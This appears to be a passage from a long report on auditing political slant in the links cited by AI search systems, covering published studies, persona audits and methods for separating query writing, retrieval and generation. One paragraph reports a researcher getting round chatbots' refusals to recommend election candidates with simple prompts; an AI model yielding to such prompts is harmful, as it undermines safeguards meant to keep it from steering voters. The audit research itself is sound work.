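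Liberals' and conservatives' preferences could cancel out even if they were strong. Suppose one answer in every pair has more left-leaning links than the other. Liberals make half of Yang's 1,534 choices and pick that answer 60% of the time. Conservatives make the other half and pick it 40% of the time. Overall, the left-leaning answer wins exactly half of the comparisons, so users seem not to care. Yet each group's preference is more than five standard errors from 50%, and an analyst who knew the users' politics could hardly miss it. She would add a term to the score:

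score = other features + b × left share + c × left share × user's politics

If liberals are coded as −1 and conservatives as +1, b is the preference both groups share and c measures how they differ. In this example, b is zero and c is clearly negative. Yang could estimate only an average preference without knowing the users' politics.

Right-leaning outlets also made up about 1% of news links or less. Few comparisons can have included one, so a preference for Fox News among conservatives would have been almost impossible to detect. Another possibility is that many users ignore the sources. Yang cites an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations to an answer increased trust in it whether or not the citations were valid.

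### Six AI systems against Google and Bing

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode with ordinary Google and Bing searches. Most of its 55,936 queries were terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025 and related questions. Only 2,281 (4%) came from a collection of controversial questions. The researchers used private browsing windows and turned off memory in ChatGPT, which required an account. Because the systems had so little information about the user, the results are closer to a true baseline than Yang's data, but the study did not test how the links would change for a user known to be conservative.

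On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) based on Media Bias/Fact Check, the average rating of cited websites was left of zero for all eight systems, including Google and Bing. An unusually large share of Gemini's cited websites, 6.4%, scored below −5. ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more than the two search engines did, as expected from Yang's data. The search engines gave more prominence to CNN, USA Today and Townhall, a conservative opinion site.

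These averages are based on a small and unusual part of the links. Media Bias/Fact Check had entries for 29% of the websites ChatGPT cited, 16% to 20% of those the other AI systems cited, and 9% of those Bing cited. Wikipedia made up about a third of all rated links, so its score strongly affects every average.

The AI systems also cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the search engines listed 10.3. Gemini gave no links in 38% of its answers and Grok in 82%. Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on few websites makes political bias worse, and point out that 62% of Gemini's responses cited only one website with a rating.

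If a system draws its links from a left-leaning pool, citing more links makes slant vary less from answer to answer but doesn't change the average. Suppose 10% of the websites in the pool are far left and the system picks at random. An answer with one link then has a 10% chance of relying entirely on far-left websites, while an answer with five links has a 1 in 100,000 chance. An auditor of a system that cites few websites should therefore expect noisier slant scores and plan to ask more questions.

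Zhang and colleagues also report that only 16% of Grok's responses had an average score of exactly zero, the lowest share of any AI system. Short lists of links do not explain this well, because a single link scores zero if it is centrist, while several links average zero only if they are all centrist or cancel out exactly. This share also does not distinguish left-leaning answers from right-leaning ones.

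### Licences and blocked crawlers

A system can favour one side's newspapers for reasons unrelated to politics. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined this in *AI's got news for you* (January 2026). According to IPPR's accompanying statement, *Revealed* (2026), the researchers disabled all personalization features, put 100 randomly generated news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions.

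ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. It never cited the BBC, which IPPR describes as Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. Gemini never cited the BBC either, and its most common source was also the Guardian, at 53%. But the BBC appeared in 52.5% of the AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. With 100 questions, a figure such as 58% is accurate to within about ten points, so differences this large are not due to chance.

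IPPR's explanation is partly commercial. Some publishers, including the Guardian, have licensed their articles to AI companies, while others, including the BBC, have tried to block the crawlers that collect web pages for those companies. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* names the Financial Times as another licensed outlet on which some of the tools rely heavily. This account fits Yang's data, in which the Financial Times was the third most-cited news source for OpenAI's models, at 7% of news citations, but was not among the top 20 for Google or Perplexity.

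Licences and crawler blocks do not fully explain which outlets the systems cite. The Guardian's licence with OpenAI cannot explain its prominence on Gemini, and Perplexity often cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*).

IPPR did not calculate slant scores, but a list dominated by the Guardian, with almost nothing from the Telegraph or the Daily Mail, would lean left on most scales. When a newspaper blocks a system's crawlers, the block applies to every user, but it can still limit the size of a persona gap. If the main conservative newspapers did this, the system might be unable to cite them to a conservative user when it otherwise would, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that it treats users equally.

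### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups in the United States run websites that look like independent local newspapers but do not disclose who funds them. In September 2026, analysts at the ratings company NewsGuard tested whether seven chatbots would cite 12 of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. They published the audit in Politico Magazine. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer told the user that a cited site was partisan.

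| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of 24 answers. Claude and Gemini, for example, differ by only two answers, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

Voters asking ordinary questions would probably see these sites less often than the audit did. NewsGuard based its prompts on the 12 sites' own recent coverage, according to a Taiwanese news report on the audit, 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*. A question about a story a site has just published is much more likely to lead to that site than a random question about the election.

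The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so a chatbot with no preference for left-leaning sources could produce the same imbalance by citing whichever recent pages best matched the question. The audit did not test whether a Republican user would have received more of the right-leaning sites.

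NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells source ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also competes with the products it audited, because it has its own news chatbot, described in Straight Arrow's *This chatbot wants to be your newsfeed*.

Two news organizations that don't sell such ratings found similar problems the following month. Reporters for NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) asked ChatGPT about competitive House races less than two weeks before the election. One answer cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 responses, about half of those tested, cited the network.

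The Washington Post tested several chatbots and found that ChatGPT cited an obscure election site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Werdmuller (2026) quotes these figures in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* and describes the site's operator as right-wing. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit organizations but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests, so a baseline can change between rounds of the same study.

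Search engines may have the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, found that AI answers and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. Running the election prompts through Google and Bing would show whether the chatbots make the problem worse.

A slant score can miss new partisan sites. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan publications Novaknown discusses, registered its web address in May 2026, four years after DomainDemo's data end. It would have no score and would drop out of the average, so an answer that relied on political advertising could look centrist.

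### Why the studies disagree on direction

Yang found that AI citations lean left, as did Zhang and colleagues. Minici and colleagues placed two of their three models to the right of Google News, and the Icelandic study at first found a tilt to the right. Much of this apparent conflict comes from using different baselines, since a model to the right of Google News can still lean left. In a study Yang describes, Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries to a search tool based on GPT-4o and found that it leaned left, but slightly less than Google News did.

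The Icelandic tilt is weak evidence against a leftward tilt in American citations because it was measured relative to Iceland's population and disappeared when the researchers changed the citation format.

The choice of scale seems to affect the size of the lean more than its direction. Yang used an audience-based scale and Zhang and colleagues used an editorial one, and both found a lean to the left. Counting the New York Times and CNN as left instead of centre would raise Perplexity's left-leaning share in Yang's data from 23.6% to 26.9%. Adding every other outlet that reviewers place on the left would raise it further.

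The effect of the questions is harder to judge. Yang's users asked mainly about non-political subjects, Zhang and colleagues used mostly trending searches, and NewsGuard chose stories that partisan sites had covered. None of these sets resembles a balanced list of policy questions. The dataset Yang used is public, so a researcher could score the same links on a second scale, then repeat the analysis with only the political questions. This would separate the effect of the scale from that of the questions, which comparing different studies cannot do.

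The studies agree fairly well that Google's models lean further left than OpenAI's. Google's models cited more left-leaning outlets in Yang's data, and Gemini was to the left of GPT-4o-Mini in the audit by Minici and colleagues. The far-left tail that Zhang and colleagues found for Gemini is consistent with this. All these data come from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for the models of late 2026.

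### What the baseline adds to a persona audit

The pages a system finds by default limit how far its citations can shift for any persona. Suppose a search returns ten pages that score −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 and +0.5, and the system cites three of them. Choosing at random would give an average slant of −0.12. The three furthest left average −0.4 and the three furthest right average +0.2, so the persona gap cannot exceed 0.6 unless the system also searches differently for each persona. If right-leaning outlets are as rare in the search results as they were in Yang's citations, a system could drop every left-leaning link for a conservative and its citations would still average little further right than the centre.

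For this reason, tailoring can look like balance. Suppose a system with a baseline slant of −0.25 gives the left-wing persona the usual links but moves the right-wing persona's average to 0. An auditor who examined only the right-wing persona's links would find a balanced list. But the system has a persona gap of 0.25, and it gives the balanced list only to users it takes for conservatives.

If the baseline were 0, the same shift would leave the left-wing persona's list balanced and make the right-wing persona's list right-leaning. The gap would still be 0.25, so an audit should report each persona's average slant as well as the gap. The audit also needs its own neutral runs, because published baselines come from other questions and often from older models.

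## How to separate query writing, retrieval and generation

Suppose the links in a left-wing persona's answers average −0.20 and those in a right-wing persona's answers average 0.00. The persona gap is 0.20, but the links alone aren't enough to tell which step caused it. The model may have written different search queries for the two personas. The search engine may have returned different pages for the same query, if it could see the user's location or account. Or the model may have received the same pages for both personas and cited different ones.

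To close the gap, a developer would need to know which stage causes it. Hiding the user's politics from the part of the system that writes searches will not stop a model from picking sources to suit the reader. Minici and colleagues made no assumptions about how the systems worked internally, so they could test three companies' models in the same way. But this kind of audit cannot show which stage causes any gap it finds.

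### Logging every step

The simplest method is to watch the system work. For each answer, the researcher saves the searches the model wrote, the pages that came back and the pages the answer cites. She scores both sets of pages on the same scale. The difference between them is the model's selection:

selection = slant of the cited pages − slant of the returned pages

Selection is negative if the model favours the more left-leaning of the pages it received. Since the formula applies to each persona, the persona gap splits into two parts:

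persona gap = gap in the returned pages + gap in selection

In the example, the log might look like this:

| | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned pages | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Selection | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cited pages | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Most of the gap was already there when the pages came back, and the model's choices added the rest.

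The searches have no slant score, but the researcher can compare them by asking people who don't know the persona to guess it from the searches. If they guess no better than chance, the wording carries no obvious political signal, though small differences in wording could still bring back different pages. If the two personas' searches match word for word and the returned pages still differ more than they do between repeated runs, the search engine must be the cause.

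Before collecting data, the researcher needs to decide whether to count a page once or three times if three searches return it. Cited pages that no search returned belong in a separate column, because otherwise links from the model's memory would count as selection. The researcher also needs to report what share of the cited pages and what share of the returned pages the scale covers. If it covers most of the cited pages but few of the returned ones, the measure of selection will compare two different kinds of website.

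Even with a careful log, selection scores can be misleading because they depend on which pages were retrieved. For example, a model might ignore the user and always cite Reuters and the Associated Press, which both score 0 on some scale. If the left-wing persona's searches return pages averaging −0.30 and the right-wing persona's return pages averaging +0.10, selection (the cited average minus the retrieved average) is +0.30 for the left-wing persona and −0.10 for the right-wing one. The model would appear to correct each user's bias, even though it cites the same sources for both. To test whether the persona affects the model's choices, the researcher has to give the model the same pages for every persona.

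### Replaying searches and freezing pages

A researcher can include the persona in one step and leave it out of the others. She first has the model write searches for a left-wing persona and a right-wing one, and saves them. She then runs both sets of searches at the same time, from a connection with no account or history, and saves the pages. Finally, she gives each set of pages to new sessions of the model, some with the left-wing persona and some with the right-wing one, and asks for an answer with citations.

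Auditors can isolate the effect of query writing by replaying one persona's searches for the other. If the model writing the answer gets the left-wing signal both times, but the second time gets the pages from the right-wing persona's searches, any consistent change in the links comes from the searches. Keeping the pages the same and changing only the persona signal isolates the effect of generation.

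Hagar gave every search on a question the same ten pages, so the user's memory could change the wording of a search but not its results. He also shuffled the articles for each repetition and used the same order with and without the memory. This is sensible because models can favour sources near the top of a list. *What Gets Cited* (2026), a study of how a page's features affect its chance of citation, controls for this by showing each pair of sources in both orders.

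Anthropic's API has a built-in way to supply saved pages. *Search results* explains how a developer can give Claude each page's address, title and text, and Claude then cites the pages as it would cite web results. With other models, the researcher can write her own search tool that returns the saved pages. She will usually have to collect the text herself, and some newspapers will block her.

The persona can leak from one step to the next. If the right-wing persona's search was "immigration wages Trump policy" and the model writing the answer can read it, that model may infer the user's politics. The researcher should therefore remove the searches from the transcript or replace them with the user's original question. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) removes the earlier search conversation and any option to search again, but keeps the frozen search in the prompt. That is fine for studying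 a model's general preference for certain sources, but in a persona audit the search could reveal the persona.

Replaying also changes the system under study, so the researcher should compare the replay with the live system. When the left-wing persona appears at every step of the replay, the links should average about −0.20, as they did live. If they average −0.10, the replay has changed the model's behaviour, and its results are weak evidence about the live product.

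Within generation, the same method can separate a model's preference for an article's content from its preference for the publisher. A preference for the publisher is plausible because Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that models recognize an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggle to infer it from an article. *Source Preference in the Wild* swaps the source names on two items and shows both versions in both orders, so each item appears once with each name in each position. Adding a persona to this design would show whether a model chooses links for a conservative user because of the Fox News name or because of the article's content.

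### Crossing all the steps

The full design varies the persona separately at query writing, retrieval and generation. Two personas at three steps give eight combinations, but these don't require eight runs of the whole system. The model writes one set of queries under each persona, and the researcher sends each set to the search engine under both personas, which gives four sets of pages. The model then generates an answer from each set of pages under both personas.

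The user information a search engine receives depends on the product. It might be the user's approximate location, which Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets a developer specify down to the city. If one company runs both the assistant and the search engine, the engine could in principle also receive account information. An audit through an API with a fixed location and no account can skip the step of varying this information, which halves the number of test conditions.

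Location is a poor proxy for politics because it can change which local newspapers are retrieved, regardless of the user's views. An audit that varies location should use several places for each party, as *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* did with Democratic and Republican counties, and describe the result as an effect of location.

The table gives the average slant of the cited links in the example for all eight combinations.

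| Persona at query writing | Persona at generation | Engine sees left-wing user | Engine sees right-wing user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Right | Left | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Left | Right | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Right | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two columns are identical, so retrieval adds nothing to the persona gap. Showing the right-wing persona only to the query writer shifts the slant of the links by 0.12, and showing it only to the answer writer shifts it by 0.05. Showing it to both shifts the slant by 0.20, which is more than the 0.17 total of the separate shifts.

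The missing 0.03 is the interaction between the two steps:

interaction = 0.00 − (−0.08) − (−0.15) + (−0.20) = 0.03

The right-wing persona at generation moves the links by 0.05 when the pages come from the left-wing persona's searches, and by 0.08 when they come from the right-wing persona's. One likely reason is that the right-wing searches return more right-leaning pages, so a model that favours such pages has more of them to cite.

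Neither step alone produces the interaction, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention. A common method is to switch the steps from the left persona to the right persona one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each step adds across those orders.

| Order of switching | Added by query writing | Added by generation |
|---|---|---|
| Query writing first | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Generation first | 0.15 | 0.05 |
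| **Average** | **0.135** | **0.065** |

The averages add up to the gap of 0.20, and each includes half of the interaction. This kind of average is called the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Including the engine as a third step gives six orders instead of two, but the engine adds nothing to the gap in any of them, so the other two averages stay the same.

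The averages don't predict how much a fix would reduce the gap. Hiding the persona from the query writer alone would reduce it by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.05. Hiding it from the answer writer alone would reduce the gap by 0.08. An auditor should therefore publish the table of combinations along with the averages.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because the formula combines the noise of four averages. Suppose repeated answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier sample-size example, and the interaction is the same for every question. Detecting an interaction of 0.03 would take about 2,200 answers in each of the four combinations. Giving both answer writers the same frozen pages reduces this number, because chance differences in the pages cancel out. Most auditors will still only be able to report that the interaction is too small for their audit to detect.

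### An engine can lean without tailoring

In the example, the engine adds nothing to the persona gap, but it may supply most of the baseline slant. If the returned pages average −0.15 and the cited pages −0.20 with no persona signal, three quarters of the baseline slant is already in the returned pages before the model chooses which to cite. That part may come from the engine's ranking or from what newspapers have published on the subject. A new engine whose results were 0.15 further right for everyone could remove most of the baseline slant and leave the persona gap at 0.20.

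*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* separates the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning searches from their shared baseline by plotting the average slant of each group's results as a point. The gap is the distance between the two points. The baseline is their shared distance from zero, which comes from the collection of articles.

"Retrieval adds nothing" here means only that the engine returns the same pages for the same search, whoever the user is. The engine still returns different pages for differently worded searches, and an engine less sensitive to partisan wording would reduce the 0.135. The crossed design counts all of this as an effect of query writing. To learn how much depends on the engine, the researcher can run the saved searches through a second engine and compare the gaps in the pages the two engines return.

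### What the providers' APIs reveal

The logging method requires a record of the model's searches and of the pages it retrieved but did not cite. The three main American providers disclose different amounts of this information. The table describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 and Google's as of mid-October 2026.

| System | Searches | Returned pages that the answer does not cite |
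|---|---|---|
| GPT models, Responses API | Usually shown | Addresses, on request |
| Claude | Shown | Addresses and titles, with encrypted text |
| Gemini | Shown | Not shown |

OpenAI states that its search log "will usually (but not always)" include the wording of the searches. The log also records which pages a reasoning model opened. On request, the API also returns a list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations. OpenAI describes this list both as the addresses retrieved and as the addresses the model consulted. These could differ if the model doesn't read every page the engine returns, so it's safer to describe slant measured from this list as the slant of the listed sources. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface doesn't offer the complete list of sources.

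Claude's log contains each search and each result. But when a feature that Anthropic calls dynamic filtering is on, Claude writes a short program to filter the results before reading them. Some of the logged pages may therefore never have reached the model, and the filtering could vary with the persona. Turning the feature off makes the log easier to interpret but also changes the system.

Google shows the searches that Gemini wrote, but the entry for search results contains only suggested searches to display to the user. Web addresses appear only as citations. A researcher can therefore compare the personas' searches and final links, but she cannot calculate how Gemini selected its citations from the pages it retrieved. She could run the same searches on Google herself, but Gemini may have received different pages.

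Microsoft says that some models on its cloud service, when run without reasoning, forward the user's query directly to the search tool. If the persona signal is in the system prompt and the question stays the same, query writing should not create a gap between personas. The researcher should still check the log, because a signal in the user's message could go straight into the search.

All of this concerns APIs, not consumer apps. These interfaces change often, so an auditor should save a copy of the documentation on the day she collects her data.

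### Results that change between runs

Changing news affects replayed searches as much as live sessions, so both personas' searches should be sent at the same time. Sending each search twice shows how much the results vary by chance. OpenAI offers a mode that uses only stored or indexed pages, which may reduce this variation, but the researcher still doesn't choose the pages.

Freezing the retrieved pages removes variation between searches but can make the results look more precise than they are, because the pages come from a single attempt and the model might write quite different searches if asked again. Twenty answers based on one set of pages show how the model treats those pages, but not what it would usually find. Generating four answers from each of five sets also gives twenty answers and represents the system better. The error bars should then be clustered by page set.

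### Agents that search repeatedly

Query writing, retrieval and generation are easy to separate when a model searches once, reads the results and writes, but many systems now search again after reading. Anthropic estimates that Claude uses one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for some comparative research.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early page that supports one side can lead a multi-round research agent to write similar searches, open more pages on that side and stop before it finds counterevidence. A small difference between two personas in the first round could therefore grow until the logged searches are very different by the fifth, even if the persona had no direct effect after the first round.

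Replaying a complete series of searches is also less natural here. The right-wing persona's third search may respond to a page from its second round. Replaying that search in the left-wing persona's session, where the model has read different pages, gives the model a search it would never have written.

The first search queries can be compared directly across personas, because the model hasn't read any results yet. For later rounds, the researcher can copy a session after the first results arrive and only then reveal the persona, as left-wing in one copy and right-wing in the other. The copies share the same history, so later differences come from the persona or from chance. She should also compare the number of searches in each persona's session, since stopping early can also produce one-sided sources.

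Xiao and colleagues used a crossed design for this problem. They varied whether the agent or a random draw chose each document, and whether the agent or a fixed rule decided when to stop. Each of the 1,200 blocks included all four combinations, and the researchers report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the two choices.

They also prove that correcting a log for selective searching cannot measure how the personas' searches differed. The correction gives more weight to pages that the agent was unlikely to open. Done properly, it estimates the average slant of all the available pages, which is useful for describing those pages as a whole. Suppose that average is −0.12, and the left-wing persona's session opened pages averaging −0.30 while the right-wing persona's opened pages averaging 0. After the correction, both estimates should be about −0.12, so the correction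 removes the gap of 0.30 by design.

### Open-weight models and fixed collections

Researchers who find commercial systems too opaque can build their own by connecting an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to a search program and a fixed collection of pages. They can then see every search, ranking and page, and other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly.

Such a system also lets the researcher change parts that a company would not expose. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) divides the system into the language model, the collection of documents and the embedder, which turns text into numbers so that a search can find documents with a similar meaning. Retrieval depends on both the collection and the embedder, and the researcher can change the collection without changing how documents are ranked. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* uses a collection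 of about 17,000 news articles in which every story has as many left-leaning articles as right-leaning ones. If a search of this collection returns mostly one side's articles, the cause can't be a shortage of articles from the other side.

A balanced collection is good for testing whether a mechanism can create a gap, but poor for estimating the size of the gap in a real product. Right-leaning outlets were very rare among the citations in Yang's data, so a commercial engine may return few of them. A model that favours conservative sources for conservative users would have many more to choose from in the balanced collection, so the experiment could exaggerate the gap. The baseline slant would also be artificial, since the researcher chose the mix of articles.

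Her system also lacks the product's index, ranking, publisher licences and hidden instructions. A gap of zero in an open-weight model is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which could write different searches and send them to a different engine.

Giving a commercial model frozen pages is a good compromise, because a real model still chooses the links. Hagar did this, drawing 40 of his 50 articles from pages that deployed systems had cited for the same questions. For three of his five questions, those systems had cited too few right-leaning articles to balance the list, so he found five more himself. His experiment shows how the models choose from a balanced list, but users who ask those three questions may never get a balanced list. He does not claim to reproduce any commercial product.

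The two kinds of test work well in sequence. If an open-weight system shows a gap that arises mainly from query writing, the researcher can spend her budget on comparing the searches that commercial models write. All three providers at least usually reveal these searches.

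## What step-by-step studies show about where slant enters

Several studies have examined a single step of AI search, but nearly all of them leave out the user's politics. They therefore help explain baseline slant but provide little direct evidence about a persona gap. The best evidence is on generation, because researchers can give a model two articles and change only the outlet's name. The evidence on query writing is newer and harder to interpret.

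### What models look up

From 17 October to 3 November 2026, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day, and traced what the models searched for, found and cited.

The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for almost everything, including the candidates, the main issues and how to vote.

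The models' citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

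The low overlap in sources reflects the searches each model ran, the pages it received, and the citations it chose. The models may have received different pages even for similar searches, so the differences in sources can't be attributed to the searches alone. Some of the differences are also due to chance, and measuring the overlap between two answers from the same model would show how much.

Models that cite different kinds of sources don't necessarily differ in slant. A model's citations are balanced if it cites both candidates' campaign sites but not if it cites only the Democrat's, and most editorial scales would leave all of these sites unrated. The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press for GPT, PBS for Gemini, the New York Times for Grok and Yahoo for Claude. Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles, so its own score is a poor measure of the slant of what Claude cited.

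An October 2026 study found a clearer political pattern in the searches. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the APIs of GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to ask the models whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, GPT chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok chose Republicans in 92%.

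GPT searched more often for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Democrats like to campaign on the first two topics and Republicans on the other four. GPT also searched more often for the Democratic candidate, sometimes without looking up the Republican, whereas Grok was more likely to search for both.

Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT-6.1 Sol relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Those sources look far less partisan than the model's recommendations, so an auditor who scored only the links could have placed it near the centre.

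Grok's sources differ considerably between the two studies, although both took place in the weeks before the election. This is partly because one study counted only news outlets, so a voter guide could not displace the New York Times as Grok's top source. The question probably mattered too, because having to pick a candidate gives a model a reason to search for endorsements and voter guides that an open question about the race does not.

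Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 of them, the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's result depends on its search terms and sources.

The conclusion about GPT is convincing, because the model favoured Democrats before it had read any pages. The conclusion about Grok is only partly supported. Turning off search removes the queries, the returned pages and the choice among them, so the test cannot separate the effect of slanted queries from that of a slanted search engine. A model that refuses 27 times out of 30 also leaves almost no choices to compare. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* also reports that every request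 to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If this hidden text contained instructions about searching, the pattern may come from the company's prompt rather than the model itself.

OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which declined to recommend a candidate when asked the same question. Parikh replied that simple prompts got round the refusals in both consumer apps and produced largely the same choices. A more important limitation for studying citations is that the headline figures cover which candidates the models chose rather than which links they cited.

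Both studies concern baseline behaviour, because none of their users had a political identity. They show how much freedom a model has in choosing what to look up. Neither tested whether a user's remark about voting Republican would shift a model's searches from, say, healthcare to immigration.

### The same queries on different search engines

The search engine can greatly change the slant of the results. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala studied a tool in which GPT-4o finds news through NewsAPI, a service that supplies articles to other programs. To check whether the tool resembled ChatGPT, they typed roughly 80 queries about the United States into ChatGPT, each in a new chat with memory off. They also ran the queries through the tool with Bing in place of NewsAPI.

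| Where the articles came from | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own interface | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with NewsAPI | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-4o with Bing | 35% | 57% | 8% |

Only the NewsAPI and Bing runs make a controlled comparison, because they used the same model and program. Switching from NewsAPI to Bing halved the share of left-leaning articles and more than doubled the share of right-leaning ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few queries. The 37-point drop in the left-leaning share would be about five standard errors even if all the articles for each query leaned the same way, which is the worst case for precision.

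Unlabelled articles cannot explain the difference either. Even if every unlabelled NewsAPI article leaned right and every unlabelled Bing article leaned left, the right-leaning share would be 28% with NewsAPI and 57% with Bing.

The unlabelled articles undermine the comparison with ChatGPT's own interface. Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude that NewsAPI returns somewhat more left-leaning content than the interface does, and they treat their tool as a reasonable approximation of ChatGPT. But the order reverses if the unlabelled articles are dropped, with left-leaning shares of 90% for the interface and 77% for NewsAPI. Because 39% of the interface's articles are unlabelled, its true left-leaning share could be anywhere from 55% to 94%.

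The experiment is good evidence that changing the search engine can change the baseline, but weak evidence that Bing favours the right. Studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Makhortykh and colleagues found that Bing's results leaned left in 2024 and 2025. The table also has no category for centrist outlets, so a switch from outlets slightly left of zero to outlets slightly right of it could look like a large swing.

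The engine's results also vary with the party named in the query. In the main study, many queries paired an issue with the Democratic or the Republican Party. For the tool with NewsAPI, the gap in slant between the two parties' results was more pronounced in four of the seven groups of issues, including economic indicators and education. These queries named a party but did not reveal the user's own. The effect would matter for a persona gap if a model added the user's party to its searches, as OpenAI says ChatGPT may do with a diet it remembers from earlier chats.

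Simpler retrieval programs, which rank pages only by how well the text matches the query, may have no political lean. Dai and colleagues used six such programs to score 1,340 pairs of news articles. Each pair consisted of one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event. The average scores for the two sides were almost identical. With one program, for example, the averages were 104.97 for the left and 104.85 for the right, while individual articles typically differed from the average by more than 5.

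The study's design partly explains this result, because the researchers had GPT-4o write each query so that both articles could answer it. Real queries can be less neutral, as when someone types "death tax". Still, the result suggests that when a commercial engine's results for neutral questions lean to one side, the lean is more likely to come from which pages the engine has indexed, or from how it weighs popularity and reputation, than from how it matches queries to the text of pages.

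### The outlet's name and the article's content

Dai and colleagues paired two articles for each query to test the generation step. They took the articles from AllSides' 2024 coverage, which came from 169 outlets, and left out the ones AllSides labelled as centrist. Three human judges compared the two articles for 50 of the queries and found them equally relevant in 94% of cases.

The researchers gave each model a query with its two articles and asked for an answer with citations. In one example, the question was "What is Trump's current stance on abortion?", the articles came from Vox and National Review, and the answer cited only Vox. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The researchers then calculated

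citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

A positive number means that the model cited the left-leaning articles more, the reverse of the sign convention for slant scores.

| Model | Index | Left-leaning share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.15% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.69% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 4.97% | 52.5% |
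| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 10.64% | 55.3% |

All five models favoured the left-leaning articles, and within each family the larger model favoured them more. The published error bars come from five runs on the same queries, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of queries. In the worst case, where every answer cites only one side, the standard error from that choice would be about 2.7 points. GPT-4o's result would still be clearly above zero, but the smaller Qwen model's might not be.

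The index can make a strong preference look weak. If 80 of 100 answers cite both articles once, 18 cite only the left-leaning one and two cite only the right-leaning one, the index is 16/180, or 8.9%, close to GPT-4o's. Yet 90% of the answers that cite a single article cite the left-leaning one. In a live search with ten pages and room for three citations, the model has to leave most pages out, so such a preference could have a larger effect.

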